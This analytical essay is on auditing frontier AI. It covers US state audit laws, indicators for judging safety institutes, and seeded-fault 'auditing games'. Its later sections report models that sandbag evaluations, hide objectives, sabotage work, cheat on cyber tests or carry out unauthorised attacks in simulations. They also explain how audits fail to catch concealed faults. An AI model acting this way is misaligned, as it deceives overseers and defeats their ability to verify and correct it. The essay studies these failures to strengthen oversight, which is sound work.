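The laws that two American states passed in 2026 fall well short of this. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. California followed in September with two laws, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026).

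| | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large developers must hire an auditor every year | Auditors may apply to become state-designated "independent verification organisations" | Auditors must register before they sell audits of the controls needed to comply with state law |
| Date | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registry due by January 2029, with registration compulsory from then |
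| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | The state must consider whether an applicant has "sufficient technical expertise" | The team must together have the skills the audit needs |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result | The fee can't depend on the result, and the developer can't control the conclusions | No interest likely to impair judgement, and no auditing of one's own work |
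| Who must receive the full report | The developer | The law doesn't specify | The developer |

Under SB 315, the developer chooses its auditor without needing a state agency's approval, and the Act doesn't specify who decides whether the auditor is competent. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found that standards for assessing frontier AI were only beginning to emerge. The Act also doesn't define a "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer has one.

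The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as part of a move from transparency to verification. But auditors will mostly verify that a developer has published and followed a safety framework, as the Act requires, and each developer sets the danger thresholds in its own framework. An auditor could correctly report full compliance by a company whose thresholds were far too lax. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which might expose a weak safety team but not a badly chosen threshold.

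SB 315 entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work but doesn't specify whether these include the models themselves. A developer might therefore argue that an auditor may read its test results but not run new tests. Developers may also restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on their premises. Those limits protect secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to repeat the work. AB 1405 is better in this respect because auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. Their reports must also describe any material gaps in their access.

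AB 1405 is weaker as a test of quality. An auditor registers by supplying information about itself, including its standard procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, but it doesn't have to pass an examination. Licensed accountancy firms automatically satisfy the law's rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's. The state's accountancy board, not the agency that runs the registry, investigates complaints about these firms. The legislature also loosened the rule on changing jobs. The March 2026 draft in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* would have barred auditors from joining a company within a year of auditing it. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

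SB 813 leaves the criteria for verification organisations to California's Government Operations Agency. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required a new commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The enacted version instead covers the selection of auditors, and it doesn't require developers to use one. Developers have less reason to volunteer than under an earlier draft, which gave certified companies a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued them over an injury. A court may now consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case, so a careless company can't buy legal protection with a cheap certificate.

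None of the three laws gives a public authority a routine right to the unredacted audit report. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the Act grants it only "with redactions". The developer may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions where it safely can. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports that the two authorities hold from freedom of information requests. The drafters apparently expected the authorities to have some of these reports, but the audit provisions don't require developers to hand them over.

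AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to give its report only to the company it audited. However, California's Government Operations Agency can obtain information from the auditor, possibly including the full report, when it investigates a complaint. SB 813 requires verification organisations to report to the agency and the legislature each year on their own methods and funding, but not on what they found at particular developers.

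The penalty for having no audit may also be too small. The engrossed version of Illinois SB 315, which predates final passage, capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

### Voluntary auditors and embedded evaluators

Developers have also made promises that go beyond these laws. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It probably wouldn't replace an Illinois audit, because SB 315 accepts a federal substitute only if the substitute requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits.

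Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. If embedded evaluators could watch staff make safety decisions, they would have a kind of access that Brundage and colleagues expect only at AAL-3. But the company could ask them to leave, and evaluators who work alongside the people they examine may come to share their views. The value of the pledges depends on whether evaluators can publish without the company's permission and keep their access after reporting something unwelcome.

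### Will there be enough auditors by 2028?

SB 315's first audits are due to begin in 15 months, but it is uncertain how many developers will need one. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues looked at the safety policies of those two companies, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Adding Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, makes eight. This count assumes that all eight have trained a large enough model and fall under Illinois law, and that no newcomer or foreign company meets both conditions. A better count should be possible in 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements with the state.

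If each of the eight developers had one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, the audits would take about 23 specialists, or nearly three per audit. This assumes that the whole price pays for specialists at $350,000 a year each, the figure IFP used for technical staff at CAISI. The total would be about 10 specialists with AAL-1 audits at $450,000 each, or about 43 with AAL-2 audits for 15 developers.

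Those totals are small, but they hold only if the work is spread evenly. If all eight developers wanted their AAL-2 audits done in the same three months, auditors would need about 91 people, nearly as many as AISI's whole technical staff. Conflicts of interest would further reduce the supply of auditors, since an organisation that helped a developer design its safeguards, for example, shouldn't audit them. California's registry covers audits of all kinds of AI systems, so other companies may compete for the same experts by 2029. The accord adds less demand, since most of its signatories probably need an Illinois audit anyway and one audit might satisfy both.

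Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, only a few evaluators had early or privileged access to models, and full audits of the kind they propose did not exist. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a similar concern about an early draft of AB 1405, warning that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly.

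Accountancy firms could fill part of the gap quickly. They already review controls and records, which is most of what SB 315 requires, and the Act lets an auditor rely on outside AI experts. So every covered developer will probably be able to get a signed report in 2028. It's much less likely that all eight could get an AAL-2 audit from teams that have tested frontier models.

### The dispute over accreditation

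Accreditation could make the shortage worse, at least at first. If an accreditor required years of audit experience and a large compliance department, it would favour big accountancy firms over a dozen researchers who know how models fail. Accreditation could also shut out the industry's critics. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on its criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts. Those engineers know the technology well, but their employers would benefit from lenient auditors.

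One reason to accredit auditors is that SB 315 lets developers choose their own. Suppose one auditor reports serious deviations in six of every ten audits and another reports them in one of every ten, although their clients are equally careful. A developer that wants a clean report will hire the second. SB 315 forbids paying an auditor according to its result, but a developer can still legally switch to a more lenient auditor the following year, so the strict auditor loses business. Insurers and customers can't easily correct for an auditor's leniency because they don't know how many deviations there really were.

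Accreditation can exclude good auditors, and how many it excludes depends on what the accreditor tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities. A small group of biologists could then qualify for biology alone and work under a lead auditor. If the accreditor judged applicants mainly by the faults they find in trials, a critical non-profit would have as good a chance as a large firm. Accreditation could also be required only for audits that the law mandates, leaving other researchers free to test public products and publish what they find. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting such research from legal action if it is done in good faith and follows established practice.

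With those limits, an open market seems more dangerous than accreditation, because a developer in Illinois can choose the auditor, pay it and redact its report. Illinois will still start with an open market. SB 315 doesn't require auditors to hold any accreditation, and the state's first audits begin a year before California's registry has to open.

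## Which process indicators show that the work is done and used?

Illinois will let developers hire auditors that nobody has accredited, so officials there will have to judge those auditors by how they work. Government institutes need the same scrutiny, because their budgets and agreements show only what they could do. Process indicators measure what an institute or auditor does and whether its work is used, such as how many new models it tests before release and whether developers fix the faults it reports. This information can be available within months, while evidence that an institute or auditor missed a danger may take years to appear.

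The table defines eight process indicators. Someone should set the counting rules in advance, because a body that chooses its rule at the end of the year can usually find one that makes its work look good.

| Indicator | How to count it | Data source | Failure it should warn of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models tested before release ÷ all models released that fall within the mandate | The body's test register, checked against developers' announcements | A dangerous model comes out untested |
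| Days of access | Release date minus the date testers first had a working version | Access log | Testers run out of time before they find the danger |
| Depth of access | Items the developer supplied ÷ items the capacity specification lists, such as a version without safeguards | Log of requests and refusals | Testers miss a danger they had no means of seeing |
| Time to report | Date the decision-maker received the findings minus the date testing began | Test register and delivery records | The findings arrive after the decision |
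| Closure rate | Faults fixed, and confirmed as fixed by the tester, within 90 days ÷ faults reported at least 90 days ago | Fault register with retest results | Developers ignore the findings |
| Freedom to publish | Unfavourable reports published within 90 days ÷ unfavourable reports finished at least 90 days ago | Register of finished reports, naming whoever held one back | Officials or developers suppress bad news |
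| Vacancies and turnover | Days that senior posts lacked a permanent holder ÷ total days for those posts; technical staff who left ÷ average technical staff | Personnel records | The body loses its skills or its authority |
| Safe conduct | Incidents per 1,000 test runs, with the time each took to discover | Incident log and outside review | The tests themselves cause harm |

### Coverage, days and depth of access

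Coverage is the easiest figure to publish, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't show how thoroughly each model was tested. Suppose developers release ten frontier models in a year and an institute tests all but the least capable, which gives it 90% coverage. A thorough test takes 15 days, and the institute had 20 days with each of six models but only two days with each of the three most capable. The median is 20 days and the mean is (6 × 20 + 3 × 2) ÷ 9 = 14 days, so both averages look respectable even though the institute didn't thoroughly test any of the three models most likely to be dangerous.

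A weighted score would catch some of this. Each model would get credit for the share of the 15 days it received, up to 1 point. The six middling models would get 6 points, the top three 0.4 between them, and the untested one nothing. The institute would then score 6.4 out of 10, or 64%. The score falls to 36% if the top three count five times as much as the others, and to 27% if they count ten times as much. Nobody can say which weight is right, so it is simpler to publish the figures for the most capable models separately, which in this case would be 100% coverage and two days of access.

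Testers who have access to a model for only two days have to keep their runs short, so they may underestimate what it can do. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

Coverage can also include tests that didn't produce valid results. In July 2026 AISI reported finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A test should count towards coverage only after someone has read enough of the transcripts to confirm that the result is valid. Someone other than the institute should list the models that coverage is measured against, because the institute could raise its score by leaving out models it never saw.

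Counting days requires a definition of "release", and developers now often release models in stages. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without making it public. The 30 days in the American executive order end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The safest rule is to stop counting when anyone other than the developer and its evaluators can use the model.

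Institutes and auditors must check that the version they tested is the one released to the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in *Safety first?* (2024) that safety institutes are vulnerable to a "bait-and-switch". The versions can also differ without bad faith, because testing before release often means testing an unfinished model. In 2025, for instance, AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The access log should record which version the testers had, and they should repeat a few tests on the final version.

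The depth score also has a weakness, because it counts all items equally. A developer that supplies five of six items scores 83%, even if the missing item is the version of the model without safeguards, which testers need to measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. For each refusal, the log should note which conclusions testers can't draw as a result.

### Reports and fixes

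Two assessments from July 2026 show why speed alone is a poor measure of reporting. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published the results on 17 July. It tested the model's general and cyber abilities, its safeguards against biological misuse, and its resistance to attackers trying to take control of it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out seven days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. But it covers only cyberattack, and its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

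The quick report was thinner, but it may have been more useful. It appeared four days before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to take the irreversible step of publishing Kimi K3's weights. GLM-5.2's weights had already been public for 31 days when CAISI published its report. A body should therefore state both how long its report took and how many days before an irreversible decision the report appeared. The second figure is 4 for Kimi K3 and −31 for GLM-5.2.

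The New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted gives a figure of six days for AISI's work on Mythos Preview. That isn't a "time to report" in this sense, because the count starts at Anthropic's announcement and AISI may have begun testing earlier.

The closure rate depends heavily on who confirms the fixes. Suppose an institute has reported 40 faults, 30 of them at least 90 days ago. The developer claims to have fixed 27 of those 30 within 90 days. The testers have checked 20 of these fixes and confirmed that 18 work. The closure rate is 18 ÷ 30 = 60%, not the 90% the developer claims, because a fault counts as open until the testers confirm its fix. If five of the 30 faults were universal jailbreaks, the most serious kind, and the testers have confirmed a fix for only one, the closure rate for those faults is 20%.

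Even a confirmed fix might block only the exact wording that the testers used and leave the underlying technique working, so testers should retest with variations. Testers can also inflate the closure rate by reporting many trivial faults that are quick to fix, which is another reason to count serious faults separately.

Outsiders cannot calculate the freedom-to-publish score because they see only the reports that came out. A body with four critical reports on its website may have finished only those four or many more. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a jailbreak would help attackers. But a body could still list every finished assessment by number and date and, for any it withheld, state who made that decision and for how long. A body that has never written an unfavourable report has no score, and readers shouldn't mistake that for a good score.

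### Staff turnover and safe testing

An overall turnover rate can hide the loss of people the body can't replace. If an institute has 64 testers, including 8 biologists, and half the biologists leave, its turnover is only about 6%, but it has lost half its capacity to test for biological risk. The overall rate also doesn't distinguish planned departures, such as the end of a two-year posting, from resignations in protest. Turnover should therefore be broken down by speciality and by whether the departure was planned.

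Incident counts are also misleading because the body that watches its tests most closely will record the most incidents. One body might log six incidents in 10,000 runs and discover each within an hour. Another might log none because it doesn't check whether the agents it tests can reach the open internet. The careless body would look safer, with zero incidents per 1,000 runs against 0.6. Considering the time to discovery helps correct for this, as does asking an outside reviewer to look for missed incidents.

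### The American centre in 2026

Two of these indicators, publication and leadership, changed at CAISI this year. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The article's sources, described as people familiar with the matter, said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and some thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

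Despite the halt, CAISI published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. The text of the Kimi K3 report gives American models' results without naming them. This would fit a rule that lets CAISI publish criticism of foreign models but not American ones, though two reports are too few to establish it. The halt also seems to have outlasted its stated reason. Officials finalised the order's testing framework in August, but in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

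Officials have also restricted information about the tests. Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal* reported that the Commerce Department removed the announcement of its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. The agreements apparently survived, since CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* still listed Microsoft and xAI among the centre's partners in July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents about its testing framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

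The centre also lost two directors. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also run the centre since then.

Fall's departure may be less alarming than it looks. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated everyone had understood his appointment as temporary from the start, and that Raman was already assessing candidates for the permanent post. But counting Fall as temporary makes the vacancy figure worse. If he counts as a permanent director, the post had been vacant for 111 days by 8 November. If he doesn't, the centre had a permanent director for only four days between Burns's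 arrival in April and 8 November.

The evidence for the centre's informal line to the White House, which the Associated Press reported on 8 November, is thin. The two former officials who described it spoke anonymously, the article doesn't name the White House office involved, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics see the arrangement as a loss of independence, which is plausible because the White House had already removed a director and stopped reports in the preceding months. The reporting line is also informal, so outsiders have no written terms to check and cannot tell whether the White House office only receives the centre's findings or is allowed to change them.

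Others see a possible gain in influence, and they also have evidence. Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested Anthropic's restricted model days before it went offline in June, but that its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. People close to the president, including his chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary, had far more influence. A White House national security memo in June also left the centre out of its section on AI threats. An independent body prevents little harm if nobody consults it, so direct access to decision-makers could be worth some loss of independence.

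Both readings could be right, since the centre could gain influence while losing independence. The indicators would help show whether either is happening. If the centre is gaining influence, it should get earlier access to models and a larger budget, and officials should start citing its tests when they explain decisions. If it is losing independence, critical reports on American models will stay unpublished and more of its specialists will leave. So far, the June halt and the removal of Burns are public evidence of lost independence, but there is no public evidence of greater influence.

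### Britain and the United States compared

The table covers what was public on 8 November 2026. Besides the eight indicators, it has rows for the reporting line and for the number of findings that developers credit to each institute in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks.

| Indicator | Britain (AISI) | United States (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
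| Coverage | Unknown. More than 30 models tested in two years, but no public total to compare this with | Unknown. Works with five large American developers |
| Days of access | Unknown | Unknown. The executive order provides for up to 30 |
| Depth of access | American models with safeguards off, and some companies' internal monitoring systems. No information on how developers train leading models | American models with safeguards off. Otherwise unknown |
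| Time to report | Unknown from the start of testing. Mythos Preview: 6 days after announcement. Kimi K3: 7 days after release | Unknown from the start of testing. GLM-5.2: 31 days after release. Kimi K3: 7 days |
| Closure rate | Unknown. Developers tell AISI about their fixes | Unknown |
| Freedom to publish | Score unknown. Published a critical report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, but keeps much research private | Score unknown. White House halt in June, then reports on two Chinese models in July |
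| Vacancies and turnover | Interim director from September 2025, still interim in May 2026. Turnover unknown | Two directors gone since April, acting head since July. Turnover unknown |
| Safe conduct | Rate unknown. Disclosed a serious incident in its own cyber testing | Unknown |
| Findings credited by developers | "Multiple" in the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | None in the same cards |
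| Reporting line | Part of a government department | Part of NIST, with a reported informal line to the White House |

Britain's institute, AISI, looks better on publication. Its blog lists 19 posts between 8 June and 26 October. One of them, the GPT-6 Astra report, found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The report shows that AISI can publish an unfavourable result about a leading American company, but not how often it withholds one. The New York Times reports that AISI shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies.

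The difference in leadership is smaller than it seems. By a strict count, AISI also lacked a permanent director for at least eight months, but it kept publishing throughout. A long-serving interim director is a weaker warning sign than two sudden departures in three months, but the vacancy formula doesn't distinguish between them.

The system cards seem to favour Britain most clearly, but Transformer, which made the comparison, doesn't give an exact count of findings. The count matters because AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Suppose the cards list six findings from AISI. If CAISI had a third of the staff and each person were equally productive, we would expect two findings from CAISI, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in seven (assuming that findings turn up independently). If AISI's count were 12, the chance would be about one in fifty, and staff size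 would no longer be a convincing explanation. Even then, CAISI might have given developers classified findings that they couldn't publish.

Comparing safe conduct by counting the incidents in the table would be misleading. Britain has one on record because AISI disclosed it, along with a list of the security changes that followed. The American centre may have had none, or it may have had some and not disclosed them.

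The missing figures are a more serious problem than any of these differences. Neither institute appears to have public figures for its coverage, days of access, closure rate or staff turnover. Both must have most of the underlying records, and publishing the totals would not reveal how to attack a model.

### What developers control

Because access is voluntary, developers influence most of the figures in the table. A developer chooses both the release date and the date testers get access, so it determines how many days they have before release. It can offer its minor models early and its best one late, which produces the 90% coverage in the invented example. It also writes the system card, so it decides which findings to credit. After release, it can end testers' access to the version without safeguards, which may leave them unable to confirm that a fix works.

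Institutes have had trouble getting access to models since they began. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute noted reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested before releasing their latest models. AISI has signed further agreements since, including one with Microsoft in May 2026, but developers can still refuse access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A developer may also prefer evaluators it hires itself. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology non-profit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play in that case. A government institute's coverage could then fall even if its work got no worse.

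An institute that depends on developers' goodwill also has a reason to soften its criticism. Suppose five developers release two models each, and an institute can test all ten as long as it doesn't criticise them. If it publishes a harsh report and one developer stops cooperating, its coverage falls from 100% to 80%. A minister who judged the institute by coverage alone would penalise it for honesty. There is little evidence of such retaliation so far, and OpenAI even lobbied in June for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Anyone who can compare AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra with its access to OpenAI's next model will have a good test of whether the criticism in its Astra report reduced its access.

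The Ada Lovelace Institute wants legislation to give AISI and other regulators the power to demand models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases. It compares the voluntary system to one in which drug manufacturers set the standards for testing their own new drugs and no regulator can refuse approval. A right of access would make coverage and depth much more meaningful as indicators, but a developer could still hand over a model the day before release unless the law also set a minimum testing period.

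Compulsion might also reduce access if developers supply only what the law requires. Companies currently let AISI attack the internal systems they use to monitor their own models, which a law drafted a few years ago would probably not have required.

An institute could reduce the problem without any new law by publishing its log of requests and refusals. Developers could still refuse, but readers could tell whether a low score reflects a developer's refusal or the institute's own failings.

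## Can the ability to find faults be measured before a real failure?

Even a complete log of requests, reports and fixes would leave out the faults that testers never noticed. People usually judge testers' ability to find faults by their track record, but disasters are rare even when testing is poor, so a clean record takes decades to become convincing. A trial with planted faults can give much stronger evidence within weeks, but only if the planted faults resemble real ones.

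### How little three clean years prove

A careful institute might have a 5% chance each year of a serious miss, in which it passes a model that goes on to cause grave harm, while a careless one might have a 20% chance. The careful institute would have an 86% chance (0.95³) of going three years without a miss. Even the careless one would be slightly more likely than not to do so, with a 51% chance (0.8³).

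The clean record favours the careful institute by only 1.7 to 1 (86 divided by 51). A minister who at first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the institute is the careful one at 63%. Each further clean year multiplies the ratio by about 1.19, so reaching 20 to 1 takes 18 clean years in total. Even Britain's AISI is only three years old. After 18 years its staff and the models would have changed so much that a minister could learn little about its current work from the early results.

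A record can also look good because it counts the wrong thing. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Managers had taken the refinery's low injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe, but an injury rate mostly reflects common accidents that hurt one person at a time, such as falls and cuts. Preventing those does little to stop a tower from overfilling. That requires working gauges and alarms, and some of those on the unit were faulty.

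The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded in 2007 that the injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of its control over major hazards. An AI institute could make the same mistake by relying on the number of user complaints about released models. A low number of complaints about rude or wrong answers is poor evidence that the institute would notice a model capable of helping someone build a weapon.

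### Twenty planted faults

In a seeded-fault test, an organiser plants faults in a system and the testers try to find them. Because the organiser knows how many faults it planted, it can count the ones the testers miss.

Suppose the testers find 18 of 20 planted faults, and an overseer wants to know whether they normally find 90% of faults or only 60%. A find is 1.5 times as likely at a 90% rate as at 60% (0.9 ÷ 0.6), while a miss is 4 times as likely at 60% as at 90% (0.4 ÷ 0.1). Eighteen finds and two misses favour the 90% rate by 1.5¹⁸ ÷ 4², or about 92 to 1. The careful institute would need about 26 clean years to produce evidence that strong.

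The test is better for distinguishing good testers from poor ones than for measuring exactly how good they are. If a tester finds 18 of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 68% to 99%.

The calculation assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones. Suppose half of all real faults are obvious and half are subtle. A strong team finds 95% of the obvious ones and 85% of the subtle ones, or 90% overall. A weak team also finds 95% of the obvious ones but only 25% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. If the organiser plants only obvious faults, both teams will probably find 19 of the 20. The ratio of 92 to 1 would then fall to 1 to 1, and the test wouldn't show which team is stronger.

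The faults must also differ from one another. Twenty versions of the same jailbreak are closer to one fault than twenty, because a team that spots the first will probably spot the rest.

A seeded-fault test needs some clean systems too, so that the organiser can also count false alarms.

### Trials with AI models

AI researchers call their version of this test an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team investigates without knowing what the fault is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three of the teams identified the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers.

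This suggests that access matters a great deal, so depth of access is worth tracking as an indicator. But only one team had the poorer access, and it may have failed for other reasons. The experimenters couldn't retest that team with better access once it knew the answer.

AI agents can repeat the game as often as researchers like, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that found the same hidden objective in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when researchers pooled the findings of many agents, since a single agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. The agent needed tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data to succeed, which supports the view that the fourth human team lost because its access was limited. The researchers had used this game while developing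 the agent, so the percentages may overstate its ability.

A later and much larger trial suggests that access is less decisive. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which sends the model a wide variety of text to continue. Tools that examine the model's internal workings did worse than this one.

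One reason is that the agent often used its tools badly or ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text tool, the agent never used it. Human testers may be better at this, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about access scores, since a body could receive everything on its list and find no more faults than before.

AuditBench also shows how much the same tester's detection rate depends on which faults the organiser plants. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs (94%), but identified a habit of deferring to users even when they are wrong in only 17 of 64 (27%). The detection rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

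These rates are generous in that the agent could make ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark couldn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless model.

### False alarms and hidden faults

False alarms were a serious problem in a game that researchers from Britain's AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran in 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging.

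The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which often brings out hidden abilities. This helped it catch the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

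The sample is too small to estimate a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. With two sandbaggers and one team of investigators, a little luck would have changed the result a lot. But three false accusations out of three are hard to dismiss as bad luck if the team's methods were sound. A regulator who acted on that team's first report would have delayed three harmless models and let a deceptive one through.

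Anthropic got a much better result when it tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Working with an automated agent, a researcher who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for both harmless models.

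The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Some of the roughly 2,100 test conversations it generated for the audit contained clear evidence against the other two. But these two had average scores no worse than the harmless models', and the agent left the evidence out of its summary. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for strange or harmful behaviour. An audit body that automates its tests and reads only the averages could therefore miss faults even when its own records contain evidence of them.

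The saboteurs were easier to catch than Taylor's sandbaggers because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that its audit would catch a model that sabotages openly, but almost no evidence that it would catch one that conceals its sabotage. A detection rate is useful only with a description of the faults tested. A body that finds 95% of open faults and 20% of hidden ones should publish both figures, since the average would depend mainly on how many of each the organiser planted.

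### Testing an institute this way

Such a test would take little staff time. Taylor's investigators spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours per model. At that pace, 20 models would take 960 hours, which is about two thirds of one tester's working year, or about 1% of the total working time of the invented institute's 64 testers. Preparing the models would take extra work, but several institutes and audit bodies could share one set if they all took the test before anyone revealed the answers.

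Keeping the answers secret is harder. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, and AISI has released the models from its sandbagging game. These are useful for practice, but testers may already have seen them, so an examination would need new faults every year.

Who organises the test also matters. Developers know best how to plant a fault in their own models, but they would benefit if their auditor got a high score on an easy test. An independent organiser could instead plant faults in open-weight models, as both groups did with a version of Meta's Llama, although the testers would then be practising on weaker models than the ones they have to judge.

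Nobody yet knows whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect theirs are easier, because training a model to show one specific behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it, while a fault that arises by accident may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder in some respects, because a team set out to fool the investigators. An organiser could reduce this uncertainty by mixing in real faults that a developer has found but not yet disclosed. If testers find planted and real faults at similar rates, the planted ones are probably representative.

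A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored how well automated coding audits could pass for real use. Giving the auditing agent real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the tested models cheated on their tasks about as often as before. Perhaps these models behave the same when they recognise a test, or perhaps even the better audits were too artificial to show a difference.

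### Comparing institutes with each other

Laboratories that test blood or drinking water check their accuracy through proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same sample, such as water with a known amount of lead, to many laboratories, and each measures it by its usual method without seeing the others' results. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for running such schemes competently and impartially. Organisers commonly score a laboratory by subtracting the reference value from its result and dividing by the spread they consider acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, while one below −3 or above 3 requires the laboratory to find out what went wrong. Environmental regulators have also used repeat checks to test the accuracy of pollution auditors.

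AI safety institutes have run three joint exercises that partly resemble this. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public question sets. The table gives the scores they published in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading test with some unanswerable questions (score out of 100) |
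|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after corrections | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

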